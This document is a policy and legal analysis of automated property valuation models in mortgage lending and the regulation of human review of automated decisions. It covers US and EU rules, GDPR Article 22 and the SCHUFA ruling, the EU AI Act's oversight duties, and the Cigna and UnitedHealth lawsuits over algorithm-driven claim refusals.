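The share of loans with waivers depends heavily on how many people are refinancing. It approached half of the two companies' loans during the refinancing boom of 2020 and 2021 and fell sharply once interest rates rose, so those years are a poor guide to late 2026. But by then lenders had a new reason to want waivers. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) describes two lenders, AnnieMac and Lower, that were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid higher fees and delays when the new appraisal format became compulsory on 2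 November.

### The federal rule on automated valuation models

Congress called for quality standards for mortgage AVMs in 2010, and six federal agencies wrote the rule that finally put them into effect on 1 October 2025. An institution must have policies, practices, procedures and control systems to ensure that the AVMs it uses meet five standards:

- a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protection against the manipulation of data
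- an effort to avoid conflicts of interest
- random sample testing and reviews
- compliance with the laws against discrimination.

The duty falls on mortgage lenders and on companies that package loans into securities, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, rather than on the firms that build the models. Some commenters on the proposal thought the model builders should bear it instead, because lenders have no control over how suppliers create AVMs. The agencies replied that the statute names lenders and securities issuers, and that both can get their suppliers to help, as they do with other outside services.

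The rule applies only to AVMs that determine the value of a borrower's main home for certain decisions, so the same program can be inside the rule in the morning and outside it in the afternoon:

| Use of the model | Does the rule apply? | Who must control quality |
|---|---|---|
| A lender values a home for a new loan or an evaluation | Yes | The lender |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac decides whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac |
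| A lender uses a value to modify a loan or suspend a home equity line of credit | Yes | The lender |
| A licensed or certified appraiser uses an AVM in an appraisal | No | The appraiser, under USPAP |
| A lender uses an AVM only to check a completed appraisal | No | Nobody, under this rule |
| A lender monitors its existing loans | No | Nobody, under this rule |

The agencies exempted appraisers partly because a lender could hardly supervise the software of every independent appraiser it hires, which is a sound reason. They also reasoned that an appraiser must reach a conclusion that stands up without relying on the AVM. USPAP does expect this of appraisers, but the research on anchoring suggests that some will fall short.

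The exemption for checking completed appraisals is harder to defend. A lender can use a model that nobody has tested under the rule to question an appraiser's low figure. If the appraiser raises the figure in response, the check has helped determine the home's value, although the agencies reasoned that only the appraisal does so.

The Federal Register notice sets no number for a "high level of confidence". One lender could require a forecast standard deviation of 8% and another could accept 15%, a level at which only about half of the estimates fall within 10% of the price. Both could have the required policies. Most of the roughly 50 commenters liked this flexibility, and the agencies thought detailed requirements would become unmanageable as the technology changed. The Dutch government has put a number into law, though its decree covers a much narrower product in a smaller and more uniform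 market. One American commenter asked for standardised confidence scores, and MISMO has supplied a voluntary version since April 2026.

The standard on conflicts of interest may turn out to be the most useful. Suppose a lender runs three AVMs on each home and keeps the highest figure. Even if all three are unbiased, with unrelated errors and a forecast standard deviation of 8%, the highest will be almost 7% too high on average, or about $20,000 on a home worth $300,000. Real models share much of their data, so the effect would be smaller, but a lender that did this could not easily show that it had tried to avoid conflicts. It could still argue that it had complied, because the duty is only to "seek to avoid" them. The agencies left out "seek to" in their proposal and restored it when two commenters pointed out that the words were in the statute.

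With waivers, the lender has no duty to test the model, and it couldn't do so anyway because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treat their models as proprietary. The borrower might not see the model's figure, so a buyer about to pay 310,000 might not know that the model's figure was 296,000. Lenders must generally give borrowers copies of written valuations prepared for their application, but they don't have to obtain one from a third party. A commenter wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to disclose any valuation behind a waiver, but the agencies said this was outside the scope of the rule.

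### The executive order of March 2026

President Trump's order of 13 March 2026 could widen all these routes. Section 6 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), tells the financial regulators to consider:

- expanding the use of alternative valuation models, desktop and hybrid appraisals, and AI valuation tools
- simplifying the qualifications that appraisers need
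- reducing appraisal requirements for low-risk loans, such as small loans and refinancings with a low loan-to-value ratio
- setting clear timelines for appraisals.

The regulators only have to consider these changes, and the section gives them no deadline.

The government's own mortgage programmes were the first to act. In June the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) asked for comments on the minimum condition required of homes with mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), including the appraiser's role in checking it (Wolak, 2026, *HUD seeks feedback on FHA minimum property requirements*). Later that month HUD cut some FHA requirements. The cuts had broad support, but the Appraisal Institute warned against reducing quality checks on valuations (Finkelstein, 2026, *HUD trims FHA red tape; groups want MIP cut next*). The Department of Veterans Affairs changed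 its appraisal rules and some regional fees to speed up appraisals, which took about seven business days on average (Nunes, 2026, *VA updates appraisal rules, adjusts fees in some regions*). In September the FHA proposed changes to its property standards, which Sinnock (2026, *Lenders should prep for possible loosening of some FHA rules*) thought could open up new lending.

The banking regulators had done less about appraisals. The $400,000 threshold was still in force in September, and on 5 November the Mortgage News Daily column *HFA, Broker, AI Appraisal Review, LO Directing, AI Title Search Tools* still raised the question of what would happen to appraisal policy. The regulators do not appear to have proposed a new threshold by early December. They announced the higher exemption for high-interest loans on 25 November, in the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies announce dollar thresholds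 for smaller loan exemption from appraisal requirements* (2026), but they adjust that exemption for inflation every year and would have done so without the order.

### Cost and speed against an independent opinion

Lenders want the regulators to go much further. In August 2026 three associations asked for a threshold of $625,000, adjusted every year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). They also asked for a range of valuation methods matched to the risk of the loan, and for lenders to be allowed to use automated tools as the main check on collateral without asking their regulator first. The associations would keep the requirement for an evaluation, according to one of them, the community bankers' group ICBA (2026).

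Their case rests on cost and delay, and it is a good one for small loans. At the $555 quoted earlier, an appraisal costs 0.9% of a $60,000 loan but 0.09% of a $600,000 one. The cost argument therefore supports a low exemption threshold better than one of $625,000. Delay is a better argument than cost for exempting larger loans, since a buyer with 30 days to complete can lose the house whatever its price.

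The annual adjustment would matter as much as the new figure. ICBA wants it to follow house prices. With a fixed threshold, rising prices push more loans above it, so banks need more appraisals as a boom goes on. Lenders see this as an accidental tightening of the rules, but it is also useful because overvaluation during a boom does the most damage later. A threshold that followed house prices would end this tightening.

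Five appraisers' organisations replied on 1 September in the Appraisal Institute's *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026). They accepted that many low-risk loans don't need a traditional appraisal, but wanted the regulators to study the effects of the 2019 increase before making another. They gave the lenders' figure as $650,000, which overstates the request. They argued that automated tools do badly on rural, new, unusual and highly customised properties, and that lenders need an opinion from someone with no stake in the loan when the risk is high. For example, a model is likely to misvalue a farm with water rights, a conservation easement and few comparable sales.

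The organisations' strongest complaint was about evaluations. Bank staff with an interest in the loan often prepare them, and evaluators have no licence to lose. But the organisations went too far in claiming that evaluations have no official regulation or standards. Regulators have published guidance on them since 2010, and the AVM rule had applied for eleven months to the models used in them. If regulators keep evaluations, the organisations want appraisers to be able to prepare them without following USPAP. That would let appraisers compete on price, but only by giving up the standards that the organisations present in the rest of the letter as the reason to hire them.

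Unlike the American appraisers, RICS accepts sampling in high-volume work as long as the firm stays accountable. Pullinger and Rowlands present the surveyor's skill and experience as a guard against complacency about AI, not as a reason to avoid it. This accountability is useful to a client who can sue the firm or complain to RICS, but it would not help an American borrower whose lender used a waiver, since no surveying firm is involved.

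Neither side has produced default rates for loans made with and without appraisals. A simple comparison would mislead anyway, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer waivers on loans they already consider safe. For a better test, researchers could use the 2019 increase, comparing loans between $250,000 and $400,000 before and after the change with slightly larger loans that needed an appraisal throughout. Even this could miss a problem, because house prices rose so quickly over the next three years that a home overvalued by 10% would soon have been worth more than the bank thought. Few of those borrowers would have defaulted at a loss to the bank, even if the valuation was poor.

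The closest evidence comes from the American studies described earlier, which found that AVMs rank refinanced loans by risk about as well as appraisals do, and that appraisers seldom value a purchase below the agreed price. Both findings support the lenders, but they don't cover what an appraiser learns by going inside. The homes where an inspection would matter most may also be too few to change the averages.

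An example shows why lenders and buyers might disagree even if they had perfect data. Suppose that 5% of buyers are about to pay $45,000 more than the home is worth, that an appraiser would catch 30% of these cases, and that 2% of borrowers later default, in which case the lender loses the whole overpayment. An appraisal then saves the lender:

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02 × $45,000 = $13.50 per loan

It saves the buyers, if they renegotiate or walk away:

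0.05 × 0.30 × $45,000 = $675 per home

At $555, the appraisal is worth its price to buyers but not to the lender, which decides whether to order it. If the appraiser catches only 20% of the cases, the buyers save $450, so the appraisal isn't worth its price to them either. Even 20% may be too high, given how rarely appraisers value a property below the agreed price.

A refinancing has no buyer who might overpay, and at a low loan-to-value ratio the lender is covered even if the valuation is far off. The executive order was right to single out those loans. The case for lending without an appraiser is weakest for a first-time buyer with a small deposit, yet a threshold based on loan size is more likely to exempt that buyer's loan than a wealthy buyer's. A limit based on the loan-to-value ratio, like the Dutch one, would make more sense than either $400,000 or $625,000.

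Better information about the home's condition could also narrow the gap. In America's Credit Unions' *Ongoing pursuit of updating appraisal requirements*, lenders' groups asked the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to let borrowers, estate agents and loan officers submit authenticated photographs through secure portals. Authentication can prove where and when somebody took a photograph, but not that they photographed problems such as damp. Borrowers, agents and loan officers usually want the loan to go through, so they have a reason to leave such problems out.

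### Revaluing loans that already exist

Banks also need to know what their existing collateral is worth, long after anyone has inspected it. European law gives banks much more freedom to use models for this than for new loans, where the European Banking Authority expects a valuer's approval. Under Article 208 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which governs the capital banks must hold against their loans, a bank must check the value of residential property at least every three years and commercial property at least every year, and more often if the market changes significantly. It may use statistical methods for these checks. Since January 2025, amendments have also let banks use models to revalue the property, on conditions that include regularly testing the models against actual sale prices.

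Models suit this work because many of their errors cancel out across a large number of loans. Suppose a bank holds mortgages on 10,000 homes worth 300,000 each. If the model's errors are unrelated and typically 8%, it will be wrong by about 24,000 on a single home but by less than 0.1% on the homes' average value. Errors shared by all the valuations do not cancel out, so a model that is 5% too high everywhere overstates the bank's collateral by 150 million, and checking more homes with the same model will not reveal it.

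The regulation still requires a valuer's review in two situations. For loans above 3 million euros or 5% of the bank's own funds, an independent valuer must review the valuation at least every three years. For any loan, a valuer must review it when the bank has information suggesting that the property may have fallen materially in value relative to general market prices.

That second trigger has a weakness if the bank monitors its homes with a price index. An index changes the value of every home in an area by the same percentage, so it cannot show that one of them has fallen relative to the market. If local prices drop by 2% and unsafe cladding takes 40% off the value of a particular flat, the bank will record a fall of 2%. An AVM that values each home separately may detect the larger fall, but only if its data reflect the problem. Otherwise the valuer's review depends on somebody at the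 bank hearing about the cladding and connecting it with the loan.

American banks have no equivalent duty under the AVM rule, which excludes portfolio monitoring because, according to the Federal Register notice, the bank has already made its credit decision by then. A bank can therefore run a model over 50,000 home equity lines of credit to check its collateral without the rule applying. The rule does apply if the bank then uses the model's figures to suspend the 400 lines where values seem to have fallen most, and the bank then needs controls on a model that it may have chosen only for rough totals. Those 400 are also likely to include many of the model's worst underestimates, because the bank has picked the largest estimated falls. When a borrower loses access to credit this way, no valuer has looked at the home and there has been no purchase to test the price.

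## When data protection law treats a human decision as automated

A European borrower who is denied credit because of a model's valuation may be able to rely on data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

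An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person has signed it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In an earlier example, a valuer signed a model output of 345,000 without reading it. The signature makes the valuer answerable for the figure, but it doesn't count as human review under Article 22.

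In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority enforced the rule by announcing a fine of almost 825 million euros for Uber, whose software had suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on how thorough a human review must be.

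The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the rewrite. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its own. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

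### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

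The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that Article 22 applies if three conditions are met:

- There is a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did, because it was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.
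- The effect on the person is legal or similarly significant. It was here because, on the German court's findings, a bank that received an inadequate score refused the loan in almost all cases.

Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, or get one from the bank, which would generally not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

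Under this ruling, accepting a model's output by default can have legal consequences. Bank staff may have had authority to ignore a SCHUFA score, but the Court looked at what banks normally did with it. A lender's records could provide similar evidence about an AVM if the lender counts only cases where the model's value is too low to support the loan. Suppose there are 60 such cases in 1,000 applications. If the lender refuses or reduces 57 of those 60 loans, it has followed an unfavourable value 95% of the time. If it sends all 60 homes to a surveyor, whose figure supports the loan in 25 cases, the model's value has led to a refusal or a smaller loan in at most 35 (58%). The Court set no percentage, but a lender with the second record could argue more convincingly that the model's value does not determine the outcome.

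### A model value that a valuer has approved

Suppose a model values a home at 255,000 because its records list the floor area as 70 square metres instead of 85. The model adds 3,000 for each extra square metre, so with the right area it would have valued the home at 300,000. A valuer approves the output. The lender, which lends up to 90% of the value, offers the buyer 229,500 instead of 270,000, and the purchase falls through.

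If the valuer studied the comparable sales and gave specific reasons for approving the figure, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even though the valuer was wrong about the area, because the test is whether a person took part in setting the value. If the valuer approved the output within seconds, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that Article 22 does apply, because the supplier's software produced the figure, the valuer added nothing and the lender relied on it. The written reasons that Dutch hybrid reviewers must give would help a lender show that the review was real, but identical reasons in a hundred valuations would suggest that it wasn't. The Court has not settled the point, since nobody reviewed SCHUFA's score before the banks used it.

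A more basic doubt is whether valuing a property is a decision about a person. SCHUFA predicted how OQ would behave, whereas an AVM predicts the price of a building. In a 2007 opinion on the meaning of personal data, the EU's data protection authorities said that the status of a house's value can depend on its purpose. The value is information about an object when it is used only to illustrate local prices, but it can be personal data when an authority uses it to work out the owner's tax. The comparison with SCHUFA is stronger for a remortgage, where the home is part of the applicant's wealth, than for a purchase, where it still belongs to somebody else. Even for a remortgage, a court could accept that the value is personal data and still hold that calculating it does not evaluate the owner.

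A borrower can avoid this argument by challenging the loan decision instead, which is plainly about the applicant, and such a claim seems more likely to succeed. If the lender's software combines income, debts and the property's value and then refuses the loan by itself, the borrower only has to show that nobody was meaningfully involved in the refusal. The valuer considered only the house, so a careful valuation may help the lender if the low value was the reason for the refusal, but not if the software refused because of the applicant's income.

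If a court extended SCHUFA to an AVM supplier, the supplier would need one of the exceptions to keep operating. Dutch law would not provide one for new mortgages, because the 2026 decree requires a valuer's approval and so can't authorise a lender to lend without it.

### The right to an explanation

People subject to an automated decision are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case (C-203/22) in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate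 to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

For the home in the example, a good explanation might be that the model assumed a floor area of 70 square metres and would have valued the home at 300,000 if it had assumed 85. An owner can check the area with a tape measure. A description of the model's neural network would be much longer and almost useless.

AVM suppliers usually treat their methods as trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to information that involves a trade secret. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

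The GDPR guarantees this information only for automated decisions covered by Article 22. A lender that pays a valuer to review each output properly may therefore owe the borrower less explanation than one that relies on software alone, even if both used the same wrong floor area.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has kept the distinction between human and automated decisions but relaxed the rule on automated ones. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now automate significant decisions, with restrictions that mainly concern sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations,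 obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The most detailed official reading is draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, which was then the data protection regulator. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have. A valuer who reviews model outputs at a desk might measure up as follows:

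| The person should | A valuer at a desk |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when this can still affect the outcome | Yes, if the review comes before the lender's offer or refusal |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, if a rejection leads to another valuation |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Only in part: a Dutch hybrid reviewer can block a figure but can't correct it, and the loan decision belongs to the lender |
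| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Uncertain, because a valuer's licence doesn't prove it |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Doubtful, if the valuer sees only the supplier's report |

The ICO expects the person to meet these criteria for every decision and the organisation to keep a record of their involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. A decision would therefore still count as automated if an appraiser only operated an AVM and passed on its output.

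Spot checks are not enough either, because some decisions never receive one. A firm that dip-samples 149 of 10,000 outputs may comply with the RICS standard, but a lender that uses the other 9,851 can't cite the sampling as human involvement in those cases. The lender can lawfully automate its decisions, but it must give the affected borrowers the legal safeguards.

The draft also excludes simple rules that a person has set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A lender's rule against lending more than 90% of a home's value looks similar, but the software must estimate the value before applying the rule. On the ICO's reading, a decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, so the doubt about whether a property value concerns a person also arises in Britain.

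The guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, describes the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Clearer rules would be useful, because the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

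### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
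- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Giving a reviewer ten minutes per file and no practical way to reject an output would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The provision on automation bias is weaker, because a reviewer can know about the problem and still miss bad outputs. The experts in Vienna mostly missed them despite a warning about the model's errors.

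An AVM that only values property is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it doesn't mention property valuation or property tax. EU mortgage law also separates the borrower's ability to repay from the value of the home. A lender's creditworthiness assessment generally can't rely mainly on the home being worth more than the loan.

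The answer is less clear if a lender uses one system that takes in the applicant's income and debts and the AVM's estimate of the property's value, and recommends whether to lend. That system evaluates creditworthiness, so it is likely to be high-risk, with the AVM as one of its components. Its provider would then have to consider how a person could notice and override a bad property value as well as a bad credit score.

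Article 14 doesn't bind lenders' suppliers yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

### Dutch tax values and the owner's right to check them

Dutch homeowners have a clearer right to check the valuation when a municipality uses a model to value their home for tax. In a dispute over one of these valuations, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 17 August 2018 that a public authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision transparent and verifiable if the decision results wholly or partly from an automated process and the person affected wants to check it. Otherwise the process is a "black box" to the owner, who can't argue with the authority on equal terms.

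The words "or partly" make this right much easier to use than Article 22. The owner doesn't have to prove that an official's review was token, because the right to check the figure exists even if the review was careful. It also doesn't matter whether the value is a decision about a person, since the municipality uses it to tax the owner.

Suppose a municipality values a house at 400,000 and discloses that its model assumed 120 square metres, but the owner measures the house at 110. If each square metre adds 3,000, the owner can argue for 370,000 without seeing any source code. Owners normally have six weeks from the date of the assessment to object, so it helps to ask for the data early.

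A municipality can disclose the data used by a complex model such as a neural network, but disclosing the model's thousands of internal weights would not let an owner verify the valuation. The municipality would probably also have to support the value with comparable sales, which the owner can check. The ruling covers only public authorities, so a borrower can't use it against a bank.

### How to contest a figure

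A borrower who suspects a mistake can start by asking which facts about the home the lender or valuer used. Correcting a wrong floor area is quicker than arguing about Article 22, and it can succeed even if a person made the decision.

Clients of RICS firms have further rights under the standard by Pullinger and Rowlands. A firm's terms must explain how to contest the use of AI and how to seek redress if the client feels that it has affected them negatively. The terms must also state how far the firm's professional indemnity insurance covers its use of AI, if that information is available. On request, the firm must be able to give written information on how it checked the system before adopting it, how it manages the risks and what it decided about the reliability of the output. The reliability decision is the most useful of these because it should contain the surveyor's concerns about the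 figure. The firm may have no such decision to disclose for an output that it left out of its dip sample.

These rights belong to the client, which for a mortgage valuation is usually the lender. A borrower may therefore have to persuade the lender to use them. The RICS standard sets no deadline for an answer and guarantees neither compensation nor a new valuation. A client who successfully contests the use of AI may receive a manual valuation with the same figure.

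American borrowers can ask for a reconsideration of value, in which the lender asks the appraiser to look again at a report because of a possible error or new information. In July 2024 five federal agencies issued guidance on how lenders could handle these requests, without creating new legal duties. From August 2024, however, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to tell borrowers how to make a request, and allowed one borrower request per appraisal, with up to five alternative comparable sales. HUD introduced similar requirements for FHA loans but withdrew them in March 2025. A borrower's options therefore depend on the type of loan and the lender's own procedure, which is worth asking for in writing well before the loan closes.

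A request is most likely to succeed if it identifies something the appraiser can verify, such as a missing bedroom or a closer sale. It is much less useful to a buyer whose lender has accepted an appraisal waiver, because there is no appraiser to ask. If that buyer thinks 310,000 is too much for the house, the practical remedy is to pay for an appraisal before the purchase becomes binding.

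## The same duty in health insurance, fund pricing and motor claims

Other regulated people besides valuers answer for figures or judgements that software proposes. American health insurers use software to pick out claims they might refuse, but many states require a doctor to make the refusal. An investment fund's board answers for the prices of bonds that seldom trade, although an outside service usually supplies those prices. In Massachusetts, a licensed appraiser is responsible for the repair estimate for a damaged car, which a computer program normally produces.

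### Cigna's bulk refusals

Health insurers pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. Before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, one of its own doctors, called a medical director, is supposed to review it. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna handled these reviews for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the illnesses that justified each test or treatment. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

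Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, the same refusals would have kept about 15 doctors busy full time. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

The system also made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna used to pay. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars. Even at $200 each, those reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so paying for the tests would have been cheaper. If the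 law had required its doctors to read the files, Cigna would probably have refused far fewer of these claims, even if the doctors had agreed with the algorithm every time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It gave a fuller defence in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in a class action against the company. Cigna disputed the 1.2-second figure in that report and said doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

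Those items may be enough to spot a clerical mismatch, but they leave out the patient's history. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read the file and overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

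The class action produced the clearest ruling so far on whether a signature is enough. Cigna's plan documents promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that this allowed an algorithm to decide, as long as a medical director "pushes the button". In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading as contrary to the plan's plain language. It added that, on the alleged facts, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

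The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also removed three patients from the main claims because Cigna had shown that PxDx played no part in their refusals. Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

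### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The second large case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients to predict, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their families sued in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that the company let the predictions replace doctors' judgement and that employees who didn't follow the predictions risked dismissal.

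UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a stay but can't refuse one. They send doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who decide each case without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set when they review whether the stay should continue.

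Even on this account, the software can affect who gets refused. Suppose two patients both need 20 days, but nH Predict estimates 14 for the first and 20 for the second. If the coordinator schedules reviews by those predictions, the first patient could be refused on day 14, six days before the second, even though a doctor makes both decisions and may make them independently. A property lender does something similar when it sends a valuer only the homes whose automated values look too low.

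After UnitedHealth began using naviHealth, its refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, and its rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. These figures come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), as quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). They don't isolate the effect of naviHealth's software, nH Predict, because naviHealth took over managing this care at the same time. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so refusals there must have had another cause. In July 2026, after new reports from the health department's inspector general, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company again. Its letter refers to documents showing that insurers had looked for ways to refuse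 more of this expensive care.

The patients also allege that over 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. That rate may overstate how often refusals are wrong, because people tend to appeal their strongest cases and doctors may send in new information. The research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed just under 10% of all refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

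The lawsuit may produce better evidence. In its *Order* of March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the goals behind nH Predict, on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and on what its internal AI Review Board did. The court refused the patients' request for the source code. That limit seems sensible, because code can't show whether a coordinator who ignored a prediction got a bad appraisal. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients' motion to proceed as a class is due on 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

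Both lawsuits depend heavily on promises the insurers chose to make. The Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides state law, but kept the contract claims because the company's documents said "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions. An insurer that had promised less might have avoided those claims.

### Laws on who may refuse treatment

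California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars the insurers it covers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Software may still recommend a refusal, but not based solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must open their tools to inspection and periodically review the results.

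SB 1120 does not stop software from approving care by itself. The mortgage process described earlier is lopsided in the same way, but a mistaken approval in health insurance mostly costs the insurer money, while an excessive valuation can cost the borrower.

California's rules also require less paperwork for an override. A doctor who accepts a recommended refusal has to explain the reasons, the criteria and the clinical grounds, and the treating doctor must receive the reviewer's name and direct telephone number. A doctor who overrides the software and approves the treatment only has to specify what the insurer will cover. Under the RICS standard on AI, by contrast, a surveyor who rejects an output has to write an extra letter. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor with a target of 60 files an hour could glance at each history and sign. It also doesn't require insurers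 to report how often doctors disagree with the software.

Other states passed their own versions in 2025:

- Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Its law took effect in July 2026.
- Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly".
- Nebraska bars insurers from refusing care solely on the basis of AI.
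- Maryland has rules much like California's, and insurers there must also tell the regulator in their quarterly reports whether software played a part in refusals.

The Maryland report is the most useful addition for detecting default acceptance. If an insurer's doctors refuse 99% of the claims that software flags and 60% of those that a nurse flags, the regulator has a reason to review some files, though it would need both rates from the insurer.

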